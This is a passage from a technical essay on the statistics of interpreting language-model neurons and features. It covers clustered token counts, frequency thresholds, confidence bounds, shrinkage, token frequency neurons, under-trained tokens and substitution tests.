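Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, published one of the few tables that give a mean, a standard error and a count for each token. At each position, they counted how many layers add a vector to the residual stream that points partly against the previous layer's vector, with a cosine similarity below −0.1 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Averaging these layer counts by token involves the same statistics as averaging a neuron's activations.

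The corpus consisted of 79,000 tokens from 100 prompts and Llama 3.1 8B's responses. In the table for Llama, "Today" has a mean of 13.00 and a standard error of 0.00 over 100 occurrences. "Jul", "Knowledge", "user", "Write" and "system" also have exactly 100 occurrences and a standard error of 0.00. The surrounding text probably does affect these tokens, since the paper finds that context matters for this measure.

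The explanation is almost certainly the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, yuchenlin pointed out in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* that the template for Llama 3.1 had started adding two date lines automatically. rstaruch's printout in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour* contains the lines "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024". Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation puts these lines between the system header and the user's message.

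All 100 prompts also begin with "Write", so the 100 documents are identical up to and including that word. Llama processes each token using only the text up to that point, so it repeats the same computation 100 times, and the effective count for "Today" is 1. The word "assistant" supports this explanation. It also occurs 100 times, but it comes after the prompts, which differ, and its standard error is 0.08. In Gemma 2, which Patrawala and colleagues ran on the same text, "Today" and "Write" also have standard errors of zero.

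Much of the table's evidence about dates comes from one repeated line of text, which affects what one can conclude from it. Patrawala and colleagues list "Today", "Jul" and "26" among the tokens with the most corrections, and suggest that dates score high because their meaning depends on context. The token "ting", which is among those with the fewest corrections, occurs 102 times, presumably nearly always as part of the word "Cutting" in the template.

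Some ordinary words in the table also have a low effective count. "Tourism" and "indigenous" occur 27 times each, but only one prompt is about space tourism and only one is about indigenous music. If all 27 occurrences of "tourism" are in one document and the correlation is 0.5, the effective count is 1.9.

The paper's broader contrast is more secure. A line break has a mean activation of 12.41, compared with 7.63 for "sustainability". Even if each had an effective count of only 4, the difference would be more than four standard errors.

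### Choosing a frequency threshold

A frequency threshold leaves out every item with fewer than a chosen number of occurrences. To choose it, one can decide on the largest acceptable standard error and solve for the count:

$$n_{\min} = \left(\frac{s}{\text{SE}_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

If a token's activations have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.1 requires 100 occurrences and a standard error of 0.05 requires 400. If the aim is to keep chance results out of the top of the list, it makes more sense to limit the highest mean that could arise by chance. Keeping this below 0.5 for 10,000 tokens that don't activate the neuron requires a standard error below $0.5/3.85 = 0.13$, or about 60 occurrences of each token. If the occurrences are clustered 20 to a document, with a within-document correlation of 0.5, about 620 are needed.

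The right threshold depends on the neuron. To reach the same standard error, a neuron whose activations for a token have a standard deviation of 3 must be averaged over nine times as many occurrences as one with a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold is convenient because token counts are the same for every neuron, but it makes some neurons' averages much more precise than others'.

A minimum number of documents per item is also useful. With a correlation of 0.5, an effective count of 20 requires at least ten documents, however often the item occurs in each. This minimum would remove words like "indigenous" whose high count comes from one essay.

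An item can occur in ten documents and still have a low effective count if 31 of its 40 occurrences are in one document and the other nine documents have one each. For uneven clusters, $\sum_d n_{v,d}^2 / n_v$ replaces $m$ in the formula for the effective count. This gives 3.2, lower than for the item with 20 occurrences in each of two documents. A minimum number of documents also doesn't exclude repeated templates, because "Today" occurs in all 100 documents. Removing duplicated text before averaging or leaving out template positions does exclude them. A standard error of exactly zero at a frequent token is a good reason to look for duplicated text, although a ReLU neuron that is off at every occurrence also produces one.

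### How much a threshold removes

Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of how much a frequency threshold excludes. For an ideal vocabulary of 50,000 items with an exponent of 1, the table shows the share of items that fall below each threshold and the share of the text those items make up.

| Threshold | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5% of items, 15.3% of text | none | none |
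| 100 | 98.2% of items, 35.5% of text | 82.5% of items, 15.3% of text | none |
| 1,000 | 99.8% of items, 55.7% of text | 98.2% of items, 35.5% of text | 82.5% of items, 15.3% of text |

The figures depend only on the ratio of the threshold to the corpus size, so they repeat along the diagonals. In a million tokens, a threshold of 1,000 leaves 87 items, most of which would be function words and punctuation. In 100 million tokens, the size of the corpus that Gurnee and colleagues used, even the rarest item has an expected count of 175.

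Real vocabularies contain more very rare items than this. In the billion tokens that Zhao and colleagues counted with Llama 3's tokenizer, the rarest 96,000 items occur about 50 million times in total. At most 50,000 of them can occur 1,000 times or more, so even in a corpus of that size, a threshold of 1,000 removes at least 46,000 items, more than a third of the vocabulary.

Many of the tokens removed by a frequency threshold are unimportant fragments. But a threshold also removes less common spellings of common words, along with most names and technical terms, and a neuron may detect exactly those. In the largest OPT model, the token detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens. The corpus had about five million tokens, and under an ideal Zipf's law only about 4,400 items of a 50,000-item vocabulary would occur at least 100 times in it. A threshold of 100 would then exclude more than half of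 the tokens for which the model has a detector, as well as most of the evidence about a neuron that responds to rare tokens in general.

No threshold can help with patterns that are missing from the corpus. Voita and colleagues searched a larger collection of more than 20 million tokens for neurons that never activate. They left open whether these neurons can't activate or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. If positions were independent, finding no activations in 20 million tokens would put the 95% upper confidence limit on a neuron's firing rate at about one in 6.7 million. Since text is clustered, the true rate could be higher.

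### Thresholds in published work

Many published rankings of tokens don't state a threshold, but Patrawala and colleagues report removing tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, which left only a few hundred different tokens. None of the roughly 200 rows in their tables has a count below 26, while many have 26 or 27, so the actual cut-off was probably higher than 20. Either way, it was too low to make neighbouring ranks reliable. For example, "Blog" has the lowest mean of any ordinary word in the Llama table, at 6.50, but with 28 occurrences its standard error is 0.55 before allowing for clustering.

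*Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), a study of GPT-2 XL, used the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each of the 12,800 neurons in the first two layers. It argues for using this many tokens because a shorter list might show only part of what a neuron responds to. This is reasonable, but a longer list doesn't reduce the number of rare tokens that rank high by chance. Neither the paper's description of these choices nor the README for OpenAI's token lists mentions a minimum number of occurrences for a token.

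*Neuropsychology of AI* also argues that tokens with high averages are less sensitive to context. For a frequent token, a high average limits how often the neuron can be off. But for a token that occurs once, the average is just the activation in one context. Picking the highest of many such averages favours tokens that happened to occur in a context the neuron responds to, so some of the tokens in the list may be unusually sensitive to context.

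Voita and colleagues' test for token detectors requires a neuron to be on for at least 95% of an item's occurrences but sets no minimum number of occurrences, so a neuron is much more likely to meet this requirement by chance for rare items. A neuron that is on at a random half of all positions meets it for 50% of items that occur once, 6% of items that occur four times and 0.002% of items that occur 20 times. The test's other steps rule out this neuron, but not one that is on only once in the whole corpus.

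Token entropy, as printed in Takahashi and colleagues' paper, needs no frequency threshold because it is based on activation shares, and a token that occurs four times has little weight in those shares.

### Lower confidence bounds

A threshold treats an item with 19 occurrences as worthless and an item with 20 as fully reliable. Ranking by a lower confidence bound is more gradual. It subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each token mean:

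$$L_v = m_v - z\,\text{SE}_v.$$

Two standard errors are a common choice, but they are not enough in the example with 10,000 unresponsive items. The chance winner has a mean of 1.93 and a standard error of 0.5, so its lower bound is 0.93. This is still higher than the real token's bound of $1.0 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.90$. Two standard errors are reasonable for a single token chosen in advance, but the chance winner is the most extreme of 10,000. With $z = 3$, the bounds are 0.43 and 0.85, so the real token ranks higher. For a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 unresponsive items has a bound above zero, $z$ has to be about 4.4.

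The method assumes that the standard errors are correct, which is doubtful for the rarest tokens. A token that occurs twice in one sentence may have two equal activations, so its estimated standard error is zero and it receives no penalty. Using a single standard deviation for all tokens prevents this, but it fails when activations are skewed. For example, the neuron that outputs 10 at a random 1% of positions produced a few tokens with a mean of 5. With a standard error of 0.5, their lower bound at $z = 3$ is 3.5, which keeps them at the top of the ranking.

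### Shrinkage towards the overall mean

Shrinkage moves each token mean towards the neuron's overall mean $\bar{a}$, and moves it further if the item is rare:

$$\tilde{m}_v = \frac{n_v\, m_v + k\,\bar{a}}{n_v + k}.$$

This has the same effect as adding $k$ imaginary occurrences at which the neuron outputs its overall mean. With $k = 20$ and an overall mean of 0, the chance winner falls from 1.93 to $4 \times 1.93 / 24 = 0.32$, while the real token falls only from 1.0 to $400 / 420 = 0.95$.

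The method assumes that the true token means are scattered around the overall mean in a bell shape. If they have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the activations at each item have a standard deviation of $s$, the most accurate choice is $k = s^2/\tau^2$. With $s = 1$, a $k$ of 20 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.22. One can also estimate $\tau$ from the profile, by taking the variation between items and subtracting what chance would contribute:

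$$\tau^2 = \frac{\sum_v n_v (m_v - \bar{a})^2 - (K-1)\,s^2}{N - \sum_v n_v^2 / N}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of items, $N$ the number of tokens in the corpus and $s^2$ the combined within-item variance. If the result is zero or negative, the profile varies no more than it would by chance.

The bell shape is a bad assumption for token detectors, because a detector responds very strongly to a few items and hardly at all to the rest. Suppose the corpus also contains a rare token that occurs four times, and the neuron really does output about 5 at those occurrences. This table compares that token with the other two, for a standard deviation of 1 and an overall mean of 0.

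| Measure | Chance winner, 4 occurrences | Real token, 400 occurrences | Rare real token, 4 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 1.93 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Token mean with a threshold of 20 | left out | 1.00 | left out |
| Lower bound, 2 standard errors | 0.93 | 0.90 | 4.00 |
| Lower bound, 3 standard errors | 0.43 | 0.85 | 3.50 |
| Shrinkage with $k = 20$ | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Summed activation | 7.7 | 400 | 20 |

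Only the lower bound with three standard errors ranks all three tokens sensibly. The threshold drops the rare token, and shrinkage ranks it below a token with a fifth of its mean. Shrinkage would reduce the rare token's mean of 5 much less under the more realistic assumption that most tokens get no response and a few get a large one, but that model takes more work to fit. The lower bound would have less of an advantage if activations were skewed, because four high activations at a rare token could then more easily be due to chance.

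Shrinkage also assumes that a rare token resembles the average position in the corpus, which consists mostly of frequent tokens. If a neuron's activation depends on token frequency, the average of other rare tokens is a better target. Like thresholds and lower bounds, shrinkage should use the effective count if occurrences are clustered. For a token with 40 occurrences and a mean activation of 2, the mean shrinks to 1.33 if the occurrences are independent, but to 0.32 if the effective count is 3.8.

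If a rare token matters, collecting more occurrences is better than arguing about the correction. Searching a large body of text for documents that contain the token takes little compute, and the model then needs to run only on those documents. The new documents should exclude the ones that put the token at the top of the list, because in fresh text a token that ranked first only by chance has an expected mean of 0, while a token to which the neuron really responds keeps its expected mean.

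## Neurons that respond to token frequency itself

Rare tokens can rank high in a neuron's profile because their means are noisy, and using more text corrects this. But a neuron might also respond to how common a token is. Its token means would then rise or fall with frequency no matter how much text was used, because the trend would come from the network rather than the sample.

To distinguish a response to token frequency from sampling error, one can sort the vocabulary into frequency bands and average the token means within each band. Sampling error spreads the means of rare tokens more widely, but in both directions, so it barely changes the average over thousands of them. If the neuron responds to frequency, the band averages differ. This check needs no frequency threshold, and a threshold could hide the effect. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 at every token that occurs fewer than 100 times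 per million and 0 at all others. In a corpus of one million tokens, excluding tokens that occur fewer than 100 times would leave only tokens with a mean of 0.

### Token frequency neurons

The best-studied neurons of this kind are defined by their effect on predictions. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each vocabulary item, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe last-layer neurons that raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If a neuron adds $c \log f_w$ to the logit of token $w$, the probabilities become

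$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\, f_w^{\,c}.$$

If one token is 1,000 times as frequent as another, $c = 0.1$ doubles the ratio of its probability to the other's, and $c = -0.1$ halves it.

A model could use such a neuron to adjust its confidence. If the context gives few clues, the overall distribution of tokens in the training data, known as the unigram distribution, is a reasonable guess. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed that the less certain Pythia 410M is, the closer its predictions are to this distribution. They chose Pythia because its training corpus, the Pile, had been released, so they could count the tokens. They then searched the last layer as follows:

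1. Take the log frequency of every token and subtract the average. This gives a direction in the space of logits.
2. Run the model on 100 stretches of web text, each 256 tokens long. Replace one neuron's activation with its average, which is called mean ablation, and record the average absolute change in loss. The loss is the negative log probability of the token that actually comes next.
3. Repeat the ablation, but restore the logits' component along the frequency direction to its original value.
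4. Compute how much smaller the change in loss is in step 3 than in step 2. This is roughly the share of the neuron's effect that depends on token frequency.

They also measured how much each ablation changed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unigram distribution $f$ and the prediction $p$. This divergence, $\sum_w f_w \log (f_w / p(w))$, is zero if the two distributions are equal. Several neurons in Pythia 410M scored high on both measures. Their effect on the divergence was comparable to that of some entropy neurons, which make predictions more or less certain by changing the scale of the final layer normalization.

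Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, with a frequency share of about 0.6. In GPT-2 small, however, entropy neurons changed the divergence much more than token frequency neurons did. Both models have neurons with a clearly negative share, which means the frequency component partly cancels the rest of their effect.

Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M has a surprising effect. When it is more active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet this moves the model's predictions closer to the unigram distribution. The derivative of the divergence shows how this is possible:

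$$\frac{d}{dc}\, D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p(w) \log f_w - \sum_w f_w \log f_w.$$

Promoting common tokens brings a prediction closer to the unigram distribution only if the prediction gives them less probability than their frequency in ordinary text. If the model gives " the" a probability of 90%, suppressing common tokens brings the prediction closer. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that, on average, the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

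A token profile may not reveal any of this, because it groups activations by the current token, while the neuron affects the prediction of the next one. If a neuron is active whenever the next word is hard to guess, its mean activation will be higher for " the" than for " Los", and the profile will look like a list of words that many different words can follow.

An experiment with repeated text shows that the current token can have little effect on a neuron's activation. Stolfo and colleagues joined two copies of the same 100 tokens and compared the activations of six token frequency neurons between the copies. Four of them, including neuron 417, were much more active in the second copy, although the tokens were identical. A token profile would average the two levels. Limiting neuron 417's activation in the second copy made the predictions less certain, so the neuron was making them more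 certain there. On correct predictions in ordinary text, it makes the model less certain. A neuron that suppresses common tokens can have both effects, because suppressing them raises the top candidate's probability if that candidate is rare and lowers it if it is common.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace the effect to the unembedding matrix. They regressed log frequency on the matrix's weights and found a single direction that approximately reproduces the unigram distribution. This direction exists in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, increasing a prediction's component along this direction moved the prediction towards the unigram distribution, decreasing the component had the opposite effect, and changes along random directions made almost no difference. They argue that frequency neurons are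 one of several ways to write to this direction, since attention heads can do so too.

They also argue that a neuron pulls predictions towards the unigram distribution whenever it increases this component. Neuron 417 seems to be an exception, because it has the same effect by suppressing common tokens. Their regression leaves out the rarest 30% of the vocabulary, where counts are unreliable, so it doesn't show whether the direction orders those tokens by frequency too.

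### Rare token neurons

Other work looks for neurons that matter most when the next token is rare. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) sampled 25,088 tokens of web text and kept those that were in the lower half of the frequency distribution and that a spell checker recognised as English words. They ablated each last-layer neuron in Pythia and GPT-2 models and ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in loss on these tokens.

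In Pythia 410M, the influence of the middle-ranking neurons follows a power law, falling by a constant factor each time the rank doubles. The top 1.7%, about 70 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, have more influence than this law predicts, and the bottom 87.4% have less. Liu and colleagues call the top group rare token neurons, which include some that promote rare tokens and some that suppress them. The group's extra influence is absent early in training and develops gradually.

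This selection method would also pick out token frequency neurons. If a neuron adds $c \log f_w$ to every logit, the loss on the actual next token $w$ changes by about

$$c\left(\sum_u p(u)\log f_u - \log f_w\right).$$

With $c = 0.1$, the change is about 0.69 if the next token is 1,000 times rarer than the prediction's average (taken over log frequency), and close to 0 if it matches that average. Some rare token neurons may therefore have a general effect on frequency rather than a special role in handling rare words.

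The evidence that these neurons act together is mixed. In the main text, Liu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between these neurons' activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But in the appendix, the correlations within the groups that promote or suppress rare tokens are only 0.004 to 0.052 across five models. A correlation of 0.052 means that two neurons share less than 0.3% of their variance. In GPT-2 large, neither group's correlation exceeds that of random neurons.

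The gap may arise because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract each neuron's mean activation. Two independent neurons, each with a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, have a cosine similarity of 0.41 and a correlation of 0. The neurons could therefore have a high similarity just because they are usually active, even if they don't tend to become active at the same positions.

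The same three researchers refined the claim in *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025). Across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, about 1% of last-layer neurons had unusually high influence on rare tokens, but no such group stood out for common tokens. To measure coordination, they counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in a group's activations. As a fraction of the number of neurons, this was 0.72 to 0.81 for rare token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones, a consistent but modest difference. They excluded the very rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently across analyses, so the results may not apply to those.

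They also tested whether the neurons form clusters that tend to be active together. The clustering scores were about twice as high as for random neurons, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models, and they concluded that the neurons are not clustered. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) supports this conclusion more strongly because the scores are nearly the same for both groups, at 0.03 to 0.05 against 0.04 in Pythia 410M and 0.07 to 0.11 against 0.09 in GPT-2 XL. Liu calls the findings correlational. All three papers have the same first author, so independent replication would be valuable.

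### Under-trained vocabulary items

Some vocabulary items hardly occur in a model's training data. Developers often build the tokenizer from different text, so a username common in that text can become an item that almost never appears in training. Byte pair encoding also leaves behind fragments such as " TheNitrome", which is part of the longer item " TheNitromeFan". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such items under-trained and describe how to find them.

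Land and Bartolo's method identifies unused tokens from their embeddings. In models with separate input and output embeddings, an unused token's input embedding stays at its small initial value or shrinks towards zero, so a short embedding is a good sign that the token is unused. Models such as GPT-2 use the same embeddings for input and output, so every training step changes even the embeddings of unused tokens, but it moves them all in a similar direction. For these models, the method measures how close each embedding is to the average embedding of some tokens known to be unused. In OLMo, an open model with public training data, these indicators closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training.

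They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that would make the model repeat a normal token, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. In OLMo, this found 175 of the 191 tokens that failed when they tested the whole vocabulary.

The number of confirmed under-trained tokens varies widely between models, with 14 in Pythia 6.7B, 67 in GPT-2 XL and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. Even models with the same tokenizer can differ. For example, GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2.

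A neuron's high token mean for an under-trained token is weak evidence of what the neuron learned to do. In Pythia's first layer, layer normalization rescales even a tiny embedding to a normal length, so the neuron receives a full-sized input whose direction is largely arbitrary. The resulting activation is the same at every occurrence, so the mean has a standard error of zero and collecting more text doesn't change it.

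A frequency threshold may not remove these items either, because it uses counts from the analyst's corpus rather than the training data. Land and Bartolo found that the tab character appears to be untrained in GPT-2. Running GPT-2 on tab-indented code could therefore yield thousands of occurrences of an item the model apparently never learned. It is safer to exclude items by their training counts or, if these aren't public, by the embedding indicators.

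### Adjusting a profile for frequency

After removing under-trained items, one can check whether frequency explains a profile by fitting

$$m_v = \alpha + \beta \log f_v + \varepsilon_v$$

and ranking the items by their residuals $\varepsilon_v$ instead of their token means. Here is an invented neuron for which the fitted line is $2 - 0.5 \log_{10}$ of the occurrences per million tokens:

| Item | Occurrences per million | Token mean | Predicted from frequency | Residual |
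|---|---|---|---|---|
| " biopsy" | 2 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| " lantern" | 2 | 1.84 | 1.85 | −0.01 |
| " carcinoma" | 3 | 1.75 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| " patient" | 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| " window" | 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| " the" | 50,000 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.00 |

The residuals show no preference for medical words, though the neuron may look medical to a reader who notices " biopsy" and " carcinoma" near the top of the list.

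The frequencies should come from the training data if possible. Stolfo and colleagues used the Pile for Pythia. GPT-2's training data isn't public, so they used 500 million tokens of a similar web corpus instead. The fit should also give less weight to noisy token means. Weighting tokens by their counts would let a few function words determine the line, so a better weight is $1/(\tau^2 + \text{SE}_v^2)$, where $\tau$ is the typical distance of the true token means from the line.

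A straight line fitted to a neuron's average activation against token frequency can miss a frequency effect. If the neuron responds mostly to moderately common tokens, the slope may be close to zero even though frequency explains all the variation in its averages. Averaging within frequency bands or fitting a curve would show the pattern.

Matching doesn't require choosing a curve. For each item that fits the proposed theme, the analyst picks an item of similar frequency that doesn't fit it, such as " lantern" for " biopsy", and averages the differences in token mean over all pairs. Liu's appendix varies frequency by pairing rare tokens with common ones that have the same part of speech and position in the sentence, nearly the same length and, where possible, the same grammatical role. To test a theme, the analyst should keep these properties and frequency similar and vary only the meaning.

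### When the adjustment removes a real effect

Frequency and meaning are related, so a frequency adjustment can make a real semantic effect look smaller. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 at function words and 0 at all other words, regardless of frequency. Function words tend to be common, so regressing the token means on log frequency still gives a positive slope. If the correlation between being a function word and log frequency is $r$, the difference between the two groups' average residuals is

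$$1 - r^2.$$

With $r = 0.8$, the difference falls from 1 to 0.36, although the neuron doesn't respond to frequency at all.

Fitting the theme and the frequency together avoids this:

$$m_v = \alpha + \beta \log f_v + \gamma\, T_v + \varepsilon_v,$$

where $T_v$ is 1 for function words and 0 for others. In this example, the fit gives $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The price is precision: for the same amount of noise, a correlation of 0.8 makes the standard error of $\gamma$ about 1.7 times as large as a correlation of zero would.

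Neither regression nor matching works well if the groups barely overlap in frequency. Only other function words and punctuation are as common as " the" and " of", so these words have no good matches. The informative cases are exceptions to this pattern, such as the rare function word " notwithstanding" and the common noun " people". If a neuron responds to both " the" and " notwithstanding" but not to " people", frequency is a poor explanation.

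Sparse autoencoder features show the same entanglement. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found that 66.5% of single-token features correspond to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% of features that respond to several unrelated things. They suggest that these tokens are common enough to have their own feature but depend less on context than the most frequent function words do. But nouns and names make up much of the single-token group, so the pattern could also reflect word type.

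Different spellings of one word, such as " red" and "red", are imperfect matches for testing the effect of frequency. They have the same meaning and different frequencies, but the form without a space is often a piece of a longer word. In the larger Llama 3.1 models, *The Direction of Ignorance* shows that tokens with and without a leading space form two separate branches in the unembedding matrix. If a neuron responds differently to " red" and "red", the reason could be their frequency or their different roles in words.

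## Tests of whether the token or its usual surroundings drive the unit

If a corpus lacks a combination of token and context, such as " carcinoma" in a cookbook, an experimenter can write the missing text and run the model on it. Experimenters commonly do this in four ways: they run the token alone, change the context around it, replace it while keeping the context, or insert a profile's top tokens into unrelated text.

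### Running a token alone

In an isolation test, the model receives a start marker and one token. The marker comes first because activations at the first position can be extreme regardless of the token there. Testing all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary means processing only about 100,000 tokens, and rare tokens are tested the same way as common ones. The result has no sampling error, so the test is a quick check on a token whose high mean activation comes from only four occurrences.

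If the unit responds to the isolated token about as strongly as it does in the corpus, the token is enough to activate it. The unit may still be responding to a topic, because a single word can suggest one. To check this for " carcinoma", one can add " the" after it. The unit should stay active at " the" if it responds to medical text, but not if it responds only to " carcinoma".

If the unit doesn't respond to the isolated token, it probably depends on earlier text. For example, a neuron for the word "together" may respond to "gether" only after "to".

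Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of the autoencoder features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small activated on at least one token presented in isolation. Activations on isolated tokens correctly predicted the top token for 39% of these features and at least one activating token for 66%. Testing tokens in isolation is therefore informative about these features but can't replace a corpus.

They also measured how much context a feature needs. They took the text that activated the feature most and ran the model on only its last token, then its last two, and so on, until the activation was positive or reached 90% of its maximum. In layer 5, a few tokens were enough to make the activation positive, while features in layer 10 often needed more. Shortening a text also moves its last token to an earlier position, which changes that token's vector in GPT-2. Replacing the earlier words with unrelated ones instead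 of removing them would keep the position the same.

### Changing the token or the context

The other two substitutions are more informative together than separately. Suppose that a unit outputs 2 at " tumor" in a medical paper. The experimenter can move " tumor" to a recipe, put " window" in its place in the paper, or do both. Here are the outputs of four invented units:

| Unit responds to | " tumor" in the paper | " tumor" in the recipe | " window" in the paper | " window" in the recipe |
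|---|---|---|---|---|
| the token | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| medical text | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| the token, but only in medical text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Changing only the context would make the third unit look like the medical-text neuron, since both switch off. Changing only the token would make it look like the detector. The first and last columns, minus the two in the middle, give the interaction between token and context:

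$$I = a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{token}} - a_{\text{context}} + a_{\text{neither}}.$$

This is 0 for the first two units, 2 for the third and −2 for the fourth. Values for real units will fall in between, and one would average them over many texts and replacement tokens.

In models like GPT-2, text after the token can't affect the activation, so only the preceding text needs changing. A replacement for the token itself should be a single vocabulary item of the same part of speech and similar frequency. The results also depend on which contexts the experimenter tries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Substitutions made only in English dialogue would miss its responses to the other three.

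### Why altered text can mislead

All these tests use text unlike the model's training data. A medical paper with " window" in place of " tumor" may not make sense, and a unit could respond to the surprise rather than to the word. A medical-text neuron may also switch off because the altered paper no longer resembles medical text, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the neuron needed the word " tumor".

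This problem affects isolation tests less when an autoencoder's training texts start at random points, because each token then appears right after the start marker roughly in proportion to its overall frequency. Rare tokens still almost never appear there.

As a control, the experimenter can insert random tokens of similar frequency. If these activate the unit as much as its top tokens do, the unit is probably responding to the disruption. The experimenter can also search a large corpus for natural examples of the unusual combination, such as " tumor" in a novel, and check whether they give the same result.

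Bricken and colleagues want a feature's description to hold on diverse data, possibly including synthetic examples meant to test it. A description that fails on unusual text is too broad, though it may still be accurate for the text the model normally processes.

### Inserting top tokens into ordinary text

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a large insertion experiment. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations on text that contains step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "let", so a detector of one of these words could pass as a reasoning feature. The experiment tested this as follows:

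1. Sample 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 texts from the Pile, in chunks of 64 tokens. For each feature, record its highest activation in each text.
2. Pick the 100 features for which these values differ most between the two groups. The measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation.
3. For each feature, rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by token mean. Rank pairs and triples of tokens in the same way.
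4. Insert a few of the highest-ranking tokens, pairs or triples into the ordinary texts. Try several methods, including adding three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and inserting tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
5. Compute Cohen's $d$ between the altered and the original texts, and classify the feature by the method with the largest effect.

The main results cover seven combinations of model and layer, each with two collections of reasoning texts. The published counts for these 14 configurations add up to 1,400 candidates, but some features may have been chosen twice.

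| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The paper's headline figure is that 45% to 90% of the candidates respond to inserted tokens, depending on the configuration. That range includes candidates with small effects, and only 23% to 66% show a large effect.

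Even a large effect doesn't mean that the feature is as active as it is on reasoning text. Suppose a feature averages 0 on ordinary text, 0.1 after the insertion and 5 on reasoning text. If the pooled standard deviation is 0.1, Cohen's $d$ is 1, although the inserted tokens produce only 2% of the feature's average activation on reasoning text. The classification also combines different kinds of evidence, so a feature can count as "token-driven" even if it responds to a token only when the token comes after the words that usually precede it.

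Other choices could make the estimate too low. The ranking required pairs to occur at least three times and triples at least twice, but the description gives no minimum for single tokens. Suppose a feature responds to "wait", and three rare words each occurred once, in a sentence where the feature was very active. These words could outrank "wait", but inserting them would not activate the feature. The feature would then look context-dependent unless one of the other insertion methods included "wait".

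### What happened to the remaining features

For the features that barely responded to inserted tokens, the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Given a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, the model proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote texts that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and reworded the reasoning texts without changing their meaning.

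A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature above half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after finding three of each or after ten rounds. The language model then classified the feature using all the evidence.

The researchers tested 248 features in this way, at most 20 per configuration, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The procedure classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given".

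This is good evidence that none of these features tracks reasoning exactly, but weaker evidence about how closely they track it. A feature could be active in 99% of reasoning texts and 1% of others, and a targeted search might still find three exceptions of each kind. It would help to run the same search on features whose meaning is uncontroversial and see how many pass.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why an autoencoder would be biased toward cue words. Suppose the model's vector for reasoning text has one part that is constant, due to a word like "wait", and another that varies with the content. The constant part has length 1 and lies along a single direction. The varying part also has a typical length of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, so its component along each is typically about 0.1.

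Training an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty shrinks each component towards zero. If the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the size of each component, the cue falls from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared length. The varying part keeps only about 15%, because most of its components are reduced to zero or barely exceed the penalty. With 400 directions, it keeps about 1%. The calculation assumes an idealised autoencoder that already has the right directions. The researchers present it as motivation for the experiments rather than as a full account of training.

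They leave open the possibility that autoencoders can represent reasoning. A feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it, or many features might represent reasoning together.

### The reasoning-word score

One disputed method starts from a list of words. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) compared solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with reference solutions to the same problems. From the words that were much more common in DeepSeek-R1's solutions, they chose ten as signs of reasoning: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

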